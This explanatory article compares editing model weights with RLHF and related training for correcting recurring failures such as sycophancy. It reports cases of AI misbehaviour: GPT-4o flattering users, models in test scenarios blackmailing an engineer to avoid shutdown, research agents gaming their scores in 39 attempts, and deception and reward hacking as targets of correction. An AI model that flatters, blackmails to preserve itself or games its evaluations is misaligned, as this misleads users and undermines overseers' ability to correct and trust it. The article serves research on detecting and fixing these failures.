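# Editing model weights to correct recurring failures, compared with RLHF

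## What is a weight edit, and how does it differ from RLHF?

A large language model is the program behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. It produces text by using billions of numbers, called weights, to process the user's words. The model learns these weights in training, and they stay fixed while people use it. If a model keeps making the same mistake, its developers usually train it further on judgements of its answers. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Weight editing is an alternative in which researchers look for the part of the model that produces the mistake, calculate new values for its weights that would correct it, and write them in.

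Some chatbots agree with users' false claims, a failure researchers call sycophancy. For example, a user asks a multiple-choice question and adds, "I think the answer is B." The chatbot answers B, even though the right answer is C and it answers C when the user offers no opinion. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from a related failure, in which the chatbot answers C but backs down when the user objects without giving a reason ("Are you sure?"). Earlier studies cited in the paper found that chat models dropped a correct answer after such objections on 10% to 80% of questions, depending on the model and the wording.

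Yao and colleagues tested both behaviours on 13 checkpoints, or saved versions, of open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Every base model, meaning one trained only to predict ordinary text, already deferred to a claim in the prompt. Backing down in conversation was largely absent from the base models but present in every checkpoint that had been trained further. The two behaviours may therefore be separate problems, even if they look like one to a user, and a developer who fixes one has little reason to assume that the other is gone.

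### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result. This running total is the residual stream. Its values are activations, numbers that the model computes anew for each input, while the weights stay the same.

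Each layer adds to the stream in two ways. Its attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one. In the example, one or more heads presumably carry the "B" in the user's sentence forward to where the answer goes. Its MLP processes each token separately. Researchers often describe an MLP as a key-value store, in which the first weight matrix detects patterns in the stream and the second writes the matching content back into it.

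At the end, the output layer scores every token in the vocabulary. The score for token $j$ is the dot product $e_j \cdot u$, where $e_j$ is a stored vector for that token and $u$ is the final state of the stream. The model then converts the scores into probabilities. The chatbot answers B because $e_B \cdot u$ was larger than $e_C \cdot u$. Any head or MLP layer that pushed the stream towards $e_B$ and away from $e_C$ contributed to the mistake, so it makes sense to look for the parts responsible.

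### Correcting the chatbot by training

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard account of RLHF. The researchers, at OpenAI, started from GPT-3, a model with up to 175 billion parameters. Forty contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps, each reducing the error on some examples. The contractors then ranked alternative answers from the model on 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate reward model to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the language model wrote answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted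 the language model's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely.

For the sycophantic chatbot, a useful comparison would pair an answer that corrects the user with one that agrees. The usual way to turn such comparisons into a reward is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out as follows. The probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ on prompt $x$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training fits the reward model $r_\phi$ to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible. The last stage then solves

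$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the language model in training, with weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts. The first term is the average reward of the model's own answers. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. Without it, the language model can learn to give strange answers that happen to score well.

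This objective has no term for false claims, so RLHF reduces sycophancy only to the extent that the comparisons reward correcting the user, which they do not always do. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports some pressure to agree in public preference data, varying with the claim and the dataset. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that preference training can pass on sycophantic agreement even when every example looks neutral. The objective also does not specify which weights should change, so gradient descent determines that.

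Many developers skip the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the same objective has an exact solution that can be written in terms of the language model's own probabilities, and so a developer can train on the preference pairs directly. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)]\big)\Big],\qquad \rho(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

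$\mathcal{D}$ now holds triples of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The ratio $\rho(y)$ is an answer's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the starting model, and the loss falls as $\rho(y_w)$ rises relative to $\rho(y_l)$. $\beta$ again controls how close the model stays to the starting model.

Suppose $y_w$ corrects the user and $y_l$ agrees. Before training, both ratios equal 1, so the expression inside $\sigma$ is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the correction and halves that of the agreement, then with $\beta=0.1$ the loss falls to about 0.63. The updates are largest on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

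However, DPO's training objective depends only on the gap between the two answers. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that DPO often lowers the probability of both answers, the rejected one by more, and that researchers do not know exactly what this does in practice. Some of the lost probability may go to answers that are not in the data.

Researchers often compare edits with DPO, which they may call "alignment" or "preference training". DPO has the same goal as RLHF, but the model never generates new answers for scoring during training. Results from comparisons with DPO therefore may not apply to RLHF.

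AI feedback now supplies much of the preference data that human contractors used to provide. Lambert puts the price of one human preference at a dollar or more and that of an AI judgement at less than a cent. Developers also use reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, where a program tests whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code runs. A multiple-choice question with a misleading hint would suit this method, since the right letter is known in advance. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe, uses about a million instruction examples, then about a million preference pairs, then about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. The leading commercial models go through many rounds of such training.

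### Correcting the chatbot by editing

A weight edit has three steps: locate, compute, verify.

To locate the source of the failure, researchers typically run the model on matched inputs that differ only in the behaviour of interest and compare the model's activations. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, built pairs from 450 questions in which a user states an opinion. The two versions of each question were identical up to the last token, which either agreed with the user or did not. They extracted a direction in the residual stream from the difference in activations, and adding or subtracting it made each of their three open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) more or less sycophantic. A search can also find other kinds of component, such as an attention head, a single neuron or a whole weight matrix.

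Next comes the calculation of the change. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, did this for toxic language. They extracted toxic directions from pairs of toxic and harmless sentences and removed those directions from the second matrix of selected MLP layers. With a single direction $v$ of length 1, the edit is

$$W_{\mathrm{edited}}=(I-vv^{\top})\,W,$$

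where $W$ is the original matrix and $I$ the identity matrix. After the edit that matrix can no longer write anything along $v$ into the residual stream, whatever the prompt. The calculation runs once, with no gradient descent, and the result is an ordinary model that runs exactly as before. Applied to sycophancy, $v$ would be something like the direction that Yang and colleagues found. Other heads and layers could still write along $v$, though, and if the model also uses $v$ for something worthwhile, such as ordinary politeness, the edit damages that too.

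Verification should reveal both problems. It means running the edited model on the original failures and a broad set of other inputs, and going back to the search if the results are poor.

With RLHF, the developer supplies judgements about the model's answers and doesn't need to know where in the model a failure arises. Weight editing needs far fewer examples, but the developer has to locate the failure correctly and has to assume that it arises in a specific part of the model.

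Fine-tuning selected components falls between the two. The researcher locates a few heads or layers, as for an edit, then trains only those components and freezes all the other weights. Gradient descent finds the change, as in ordinary fine-tuning, so the researcher doesn't need a formula for it.

LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, resembles a weight edit but is different. It leaves the original matrix $W$ fixed and learns an addition $BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has nearly 17 million entries, a rank-8 addition has only 65,536 numbers to learn. The low rank limits the form of the change but does not by itself target the parts responsible for a failure, and developers commonly apply LoRA to every layer.

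### Remedies that leave the weights alone

Developers often try quicker tools first. One is the system prompt, a hidden instruction at the start of every conversation, and Lambert lists patching behaviour among its ordinary uses. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the harm, then on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. The prompt change altered only the model's input, while the rollback replaced the whole set of weights.

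An output filter checks an answer before the user sees it and can block or replace it. This suits failures that are visible in the text itself, such as slurs. A filter for false agreement would have to detect that the claim the model agreed with was false.

Activation steering is the method closest to weight editing, and people easily confuse the two. Steering adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs, such as the sycophancy direction with its sign reversed. Finding this vector can be identical to the first step of an edit. But steering leaves the weights on disk unchanged, so it has to be repeated on every run, in software that gives access to the model's activations. An edit changes the weights themselves, so every copy of the edited file includes it.

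### Four tests for any correction

A correction, whether made by training or by editing, should work on the reported cases, carry over to rephrased and new ones, leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged, and persist through later training.

Even the reported cases can mislead, because a model can stop switching to the user's answer without becoming less deferential. Yao and colleagues define a model's lead as the log-probability of its own answer minus that of the answer the user suggests, and the push as the amount by which the suggestion shrinks this lead. The model switches only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose the model's answer, C, leads the user's answer, B, by 3, and the suggestion pushes by 4. One correction might cut the push to 2, while another might leave the push at 4 and raise the lead to 5. Either would stop the model from switching, but the second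 would do so by making it more stubborn, which doesn't help when its own answer is wrong.

Carrying over is harder to show because sycophancy takes several forms, which may not change together. Yang and colleagues tested SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, before and after its developers' full course of later training. Afterward, it abandoned correct answers under rebuttal less often (42.6%, down from 65.9%) but echoed users' opinions more often (91.7%, up from 71.4%). A test of rebuttals alone would have shown only the improvement. At a minimum, the test set for the running example should include claims from a friend or a professor as well as from the user, and objections that come after the answer.

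Sparing other behaviour means that the model still writes fluent text and keeps its skills. A common quick check is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Both training and editing can damage these abilities. Ouyang and colleagues saw scores on several public language benchmarks drop during RLHF, and recovered most of the loss by mixing in updates on the original kind of training text. For this particular failure, a chatbot that has stopped giving way to users' false claims should also still accept their true corrections.

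Developers keep training their models after release, so it matters whether an edit survives. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, each with new post-training. If a round of training starts from an earlier copy of the model, the edit is missing and developers have to compute it again. If the round starts from the edited weights, the edit may fade. The evidence so far comes mostly from edits to stored facts. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on unrelated data usually weakened them. In the worst case, 1,000 edits to the open model Llama2 by a method called AlphaEdit, the success rate fell from 93.23% to 50.45% after LoRA training. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that edited facts lasted less well than facts from the original training. It suggests that this is because an edit puts its content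 in one or a few layers, often based on a single phrasing, whereas original training spreads a fact over many layers and phrasings. Edits lasted better when later training left the edited layer unchanged.

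## Why can a failure keep coming back under RLHF?

In the cases that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written up, a failure that developers thought they had fixed usually came back because the reward favoured the wrong thing, a habit passed from one model's outputs into another model's training data, or the training data left out a kind of situation. The case for editing weights rests largely on the complaints that RLHF costs too much, has too many interacting parts, and is a clumsy way to fix one narrow fault. Each complaint is partly right, but none quite explains why failures return.

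### What a correction costs

Preference data is expensive when people supply the judgements. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, August 2026) put the number of human comparisons used for Llama 2-Chat, Meta's 2023 model, at over 1.4 million. At the prices Lambert gives, that many judgements would cost at least $1.4 million from people but under $14,000 from AI judges. Tülu 3 used fewer preference pairs, roughly 300,000 by Chen and colleagues' count or a million by Lambert's.

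A developer who wants to change one behaviour doesn't have to repeat the whole procedure either. Chen and colleagues reduced failures such as deception and sycophancy in open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters by training them for about 30 minutes on one H200, an Nvidia data-centre chip. The amount of training the largest models need is harder to estimate, because developers publish little about it. Anthropic describes one set of just over 2,000 training examples as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. If that ratio counts examples, the full procedure uses 30 million or more.

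The larger expense in a narrow fix is probably people's time. Someone has to notice the failure, work out its cause, choose the training data and check the result, and Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Weight editing removes only the expense of the training run, because researchers still have to find the responsible component and test the model afterwards. For a small model, this may save half an hour on one chip. It should save more for a big model, but searching and testing also cost more.

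### Many rewards at once

The complaint about complexity has better support, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the clearest example. OpenAI trained each version with supervised fine-tuning on example answers from people or existing models, and then with reinforcement learning. Reward signals from several sources measured whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users liked it. The developers had to choose the signals and how much weight to give each one.

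The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that users' ratings sometimes favoured agreeable answers.

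A small calculation shows how this can happen even when every signal is useful. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest correction 0.4 higher than a flattering answer, and the thumbs data scores the flattering answer 0.6 higher. With weights of 70% and 30%, the correction scores 0.10 higher overall. With equal weights, the flattering answer scores 0.10 higher, and reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards it on every such prompt. These numbers are invented; OpenAI has not published its own. Several small adjustments that would each leave the correction with the higher score can together give the flattering answer the higher score.

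OpenAI's tests before the launch did not catch the problem. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and none of the tests that decided a launch measured it. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April and had noticed a problem by Sunday the 27th. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from the days after the rollback, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

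The rollback undid the whole update, including any improvements, rather than repairing the fault. For the longer term, OpenAI planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, revise its training techniques and system prompts, and treat behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch.

Editing the model's weights might have removed the flattery and kept the improvements, but OpenAI did not report trying it. An edit would also have needed the sycophancy test that the launch process lacked. And it would have left the reward weights unchanged, so the next version would have been trained under the same incentives.

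### OpenAI's goblins

In a case from a year later, a small reward error survived several releases. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. The habit became visible in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in a check of verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody found the increases especially alarming at the time, and the habit persisted.

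Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated under one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. This personality, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that instructed the model to use playful language and show enthusiasm for science. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin" in them. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate for all the other settings combined. A habit learned from internet text would presumably have been spread more evenly across settings.

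The prompt explained some of the quirkiness, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score outputs with either word higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

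The objective that Rafailov and colleagues solved gives a sense of how a slight preference turns into a habit. Its exact solution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

If two answers to the same prompt differ only in that one mentions a goblin, and the goblin version's reward is higher by $\delta$, training multiplies the odds of that version over the plain one by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta=0.1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the factor is about 2.7. If the next model learns from these outputs and is then trained with the same reward, the factor rises to 7.4, and after a third round to 20. Real training stops short of the exact solution and OpenAI's objective may differ, but the compounding would work in much the same way.

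Goblins also appeared in conversations where nobody had chosen Nerdy, even though OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt. It concluded that the style had transferred from samples with the prompt to samples without it.

Training the model on its own outputs then made the problem worse. Some of its answers from reinforcement learning went into the data for supervised fine-tuning, where the model learned to imitate them, including their mentions of goblins. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found mentions of frogs, but most of these were legitimate.

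OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, which reduced mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data containing the creature words, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to the model's developer prompt in Codex telling it to avoid mentioning creatures, and published a command for users who wanted the mentions back.

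The account reports no weight edit. GPT-5.5 looks like a good candidate for one, since training was over, the fault was narrow and easy to count, and the only remedy left was a prompt. An edit would have had to preserve legitimate mentions of goblins, such as those in a fantasy story. With the bad reward still in place, training would have kept producing the fault, and each new model would have needed another edit.

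OpenAI found the cause by comparing outputs and reward scores, without looking inside the model. If a failure is tied to one prompt or one reward, counting where it appears may reveal the cause sooner than searching for the responsible components.

### Habits that pass from model to model

Work at Google DeepMind suggests that filtering out the offending examples often doesn't fully solve the reuse problem. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied three traits, which they call hereditary, in a version of Gemini trained only with supervised fine-tuning after initial training: expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. The main cause of the last two was a surprising transfer from the teacher, the model that had written the example answers.

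In their most telling result, the date confusion and the blackmail went away when a different teacher answered small sets of suspicious prompts, but both traits stayed when the researchers simply dropped those prompts from the data. Negative emotion depended less on the teacher. Engels and Nanda are still unsure which features of the data let a trait survive filtering. One of their seven hypotheses is that some examples may show the trait too mildly for the filter to detect. Another is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from unrelated data, provided that a model with the same starting weights produced the data.

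Mentions of goblins are easier to filter out of training data than examples of blackmail, because a program can search for the word "goblin". OpenAI's account gives no figures for a model trained after the clean-up, so it doesn't show how well the filter worked.

These results also give reason not to blame RLHF for everything a finished model does. In an earlier post in the same series, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seemed to come from the combination of initial training and supervised fine-tuning, with little contribution from reinforcement learning. The team had not expected this and warns against extending it to other model families. The goblins, by contrast, started with a reward and then entered the fine-tuning data. A developer who assumes that the last stage of training caused a failure may rewrite the reward without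 fixing it.

Weight editing has an advantage here because it changes the finished weights, so a successful edit corrects the problem whichever training stage caused it. A successor trained on the edited model's outputs might also inherit fewer problems. But if an edit only hides a trait from tests, the trait might still pass to the successor through subliminal learning.

### Training on the failing cases

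The third complaint is that training works poorly on narrow faults. Anthropic's experience with blackmail supports a somewhat different complaint. In an earlier case study, the company put models from several developers into fictional dilemmas where they could act on their own, for example by sending emails. Some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behavior out of Claude.

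The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios similar in structure to the test, each of which gave the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not take the unethical option, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Although every example showed the right behaviour in a situation close to the test, the average misbehaviour rate fell only from 22% to 15% across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

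Next they changed how they generated the answers. They added instructions to the system prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty or respect established rules, and deleted those instructions before training. The resulting answers discussed the ethics of the situation instead of just avoiding the bad option, and training on them worked far better. Training on a very different dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, also worked far better.

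| Supervised fine-tuning data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, answers that give reasons | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth as much text. Its quality mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% without the last preparation step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why.

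More importantly, training on scenarios like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in Anthropic's separate automated audits, which put the model in many other kinds of situation. The model trained on advice did best on the audits' overall measure of misaligned behaviour. Similarly, the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because the test can no longer be used to detect the misbehaviour, even though most of the problem remains.

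The researchers attributed the blackmail to a gap in training coverage, rather than to rewards that accidentally encouraged it or to another part of training that generalised badly. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all the data meant to make it helpful, honest and harmless came from ordinary RLHF on chat, without any tools for the model to use. Given tools and a dramatic plot, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned about AI characters from fiction and other text. Consistent with this, it misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Misbehaviour also fell during reinforcement learning even in the baseline run, which would be odd if the rewards were encouraging it.

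More RLHF of the same kind might not have closed the gap, because RLHF cannot correct a failure that the reward model does not detect. When the researchers used the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF to select good transcripts, the results were even worse than with their first filter. They think the preference model, like Claude itself, was a poor judge of proper behaviour in these situations.

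Two other changes helped. The first was to train the model, before any chat training, on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well. In one experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. On a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The second change was to add tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to the existing chat tasks used in reinforcement learning. Scores on the blackmail-type tests then improved faster, even though the tools were not useful for any of the tasks.

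Most of this work used supervised fine-tuning and document training, so it is weaker evidence about RLHF itself, though Kutasov and colleagues say they have used the same prompts in reinforcement learning with similar effects. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating. The general problem persists at Anthropic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His team now spends much of its time looking for the causes of unwanted behaviour, including attacks by AI systems on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

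So training can make a narrow fix. Kutasov and colleagues think it makes sense to train directly on the failing cases when the problem is narrow, such as susceptibility to one particular jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals). But developers have little control over how far training's effects reach. A reward confined to one personality changed the model everywhere, while thousands of examples of resisting temptation changed little beyond the test. An edit offers more control in principle, because the researcher chooses what to change. But researchers usually compute edits from examples too, so an edit computed from blackmail scenarios could just as easily make the model pass the blackmail test without fixing the wider problem.

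### Handing the work to AI agents

Defenders of training can reply that careful training fixed the blackmail problem, at least as far as Anthropic's tests can detect, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on them. The fix took many rounds of guessing at a cause, building a dataset and testing the result. AI agents can now do much of that work.

Chen and colleagues built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten failures to reduce, one at a time, in open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included sycophancy, deception, hallucination, compliance with jailbreaks and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing results as they repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model and checked its scores. They could not use benchmark data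 or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

On each benchmark the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

$$\mathrm{closed}(b)=\frac{\mathrm{score}_b-\mathrm{baseline}_b}{\mathrm{optimum}_b-\mathrm{baseline}_b},$$

and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks for the failure. A method that left any one of them at or below its starting level scored zero overall. This guards against the narrow success that Kutasov and colleagues describe, and it seems to matter: when the agents worked on a single benchmark, the result did not generalise.

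According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the methods closed 85% of the gap on average. Sycophancy was much harder. In two single runs of the complete system on a 2-billion-parameter model, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

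Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

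Each agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost less than $1,000, not counting about 75 hours on one chip to train 150 candidates. An earlier Anthropic project, on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, cost $22 per agent-hour, including model training. Both rates are far below $150, which further weakens the complaint about cost.

The side effects deserve more attention than they get in the headline results. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged general knowledge, arithmetic or the ability to follow instructions, but their samples were small, and only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points counted. Instruction-following got worse in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. As they put it, the check ruled out a collapse but did not show that abilities were unchanged. They also did not test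 whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so the doubts about how long an edit lasts apply to these fixes too.

In one experiment with a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had been through little of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write training data but not invent new training methods. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap across all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8 reached 72% after the full production procedure.

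All this depends on having a good measurement. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that handing alignment research to AI agents could produce "catastrophically misleading safety cases" (persuasive but wrong arguments that a system is safe), even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues answer that their agents work on problems where a benchmark, rather than a fallible person, decides whether a fix has worked. That is a fair answer for well-studied failures, but it would not have helped with the goblins before somebody thought to count them, or with GPT-4o, whose automated tests looked fine. A monitor also confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score, though none of these attempts became a reported result.

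The agents' methods were mostly not RLHF in the full sense. Against sycophancy, 98% of the proposals fine-tuned the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and Anthropic adds that the agents used activation steering to make those answers cleaner. Against power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, usually DPO. Against jailbreaks, the agents combined fine-tuning with an edit to the model's refusal direction, a direction in its activations connected with declining requests. The agents could use any kind of intervention but mainly chose training, and they worked with the model's internals to support it. Chen and colleagues attribute this preference to what dominates the published literature, so the agents' choice is weak evidence of which approach is better.

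## How do researchers find the components behind a behaviour?

To find the source of a failure, researchers can read the model's activations for signs of it, or change some activations and see how the answer changes. Reading takes less compute, but it turns up many components that hold the relevant information and barely affect the output. Editing one of those would achieve little, so a search that leads to an edit should also test the effect of changing activations.

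### Switching a component off

The simplest intervention is ablation, which means switching a component off and running the model again. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used it on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with only 144 attention heads. The model had to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. After "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed a drink to", for example, the next word should be "Mary". The paper measured success as the output score for "Mary" minus the score for "John".

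Zeroing, the crudest form of ablation, replaces a head's output with zeros. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on the head's usual output, so zeroing can break more than the function under study. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way and switched to mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over similar sentences containing other names. The average preserves the information that there is a name but not which name it is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, suggests zeroing when no matched pair of inputs is available, but warns that doing so puts the model in a state outside its normal range.

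### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching replaces a component's output with its value from a different run. In the running example, the clean prompt is the bare question, and the altered prompt adds "I think the answer is B." The measure is the output score of C, the right answer, minus that of B. Suppose it is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the altered one. The researcher runs the altered prompt again but overwrites one head's output with the value recorded on the clean prompt, and the score rises to 1. The share of the effect that this head recovers is

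$$\frac{s_{\mathrm{patched}}-s_{\mathrm{altered}}}{s_{\mathrm{clean}}-s_{\mathrm{altered}}}=\frac{1-0}{4-0}=25\%.$$

The shares of different heads need not add up to 100%, because heads affect one another.

The direction of copying also matters. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying clean values into the altered run tests which components are enough to restore the behaviour, while copying altered values into the clean run tests which ones the behaviour needs. If two heads each carry the user's "B" forward, restoring one may change little because the other still delivers the "B". But copying either head's altered value into the clean run might be enough to cause the mistake.

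Causal tracing is a version of patching that damages the prompt with random noise instead of rewriting it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used it to find where GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) recalls facts, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. Meng and colleagues ran each prompt normally, then with noise added to the subject's tokens, then with the same noise but one internal state restored to its normal value. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 of the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs around that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6, which is why they then edited an MLP layer.

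The results of activation patching can depend on how the experiment is set up. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that using a different measure or altering the prompt in a different way could lead to different conclusions in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

### Following one route

Ordinary patching measures the total effect of a change, including effects that pass through later heads. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, measures the effect along a single path. They took a head's output from a sentence with random names and inserted it into the original run, but only along the direct path to the model's output, while the other heads kept their original values. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. Three of them copied the right name to the output, and two made that name less likely.

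Wang and colleagues then repeated the procedure with the three name-copying heads as the destination, to find which earlier heads controlled what those three attended to. Working backwards, they assembled a circuit of 26 heads that accounts for most of the model's performance on the task.

In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) applied path patching to sycophancy in chat models. They compared how strongly the model leaned towards an apology when a user objected to its answer and when a user agreed with it. In Llama-2-13B, about 4% of the attention heads had a noticeable effect. Mean-ablating these heads one after another cut the rate of apologies from 100% to 18%, but accuracy after the objection rose only from 30% to a little over 40%. The search had selected heads by their effect on apologies, and a model can stop apologising and still give a wrong answer.

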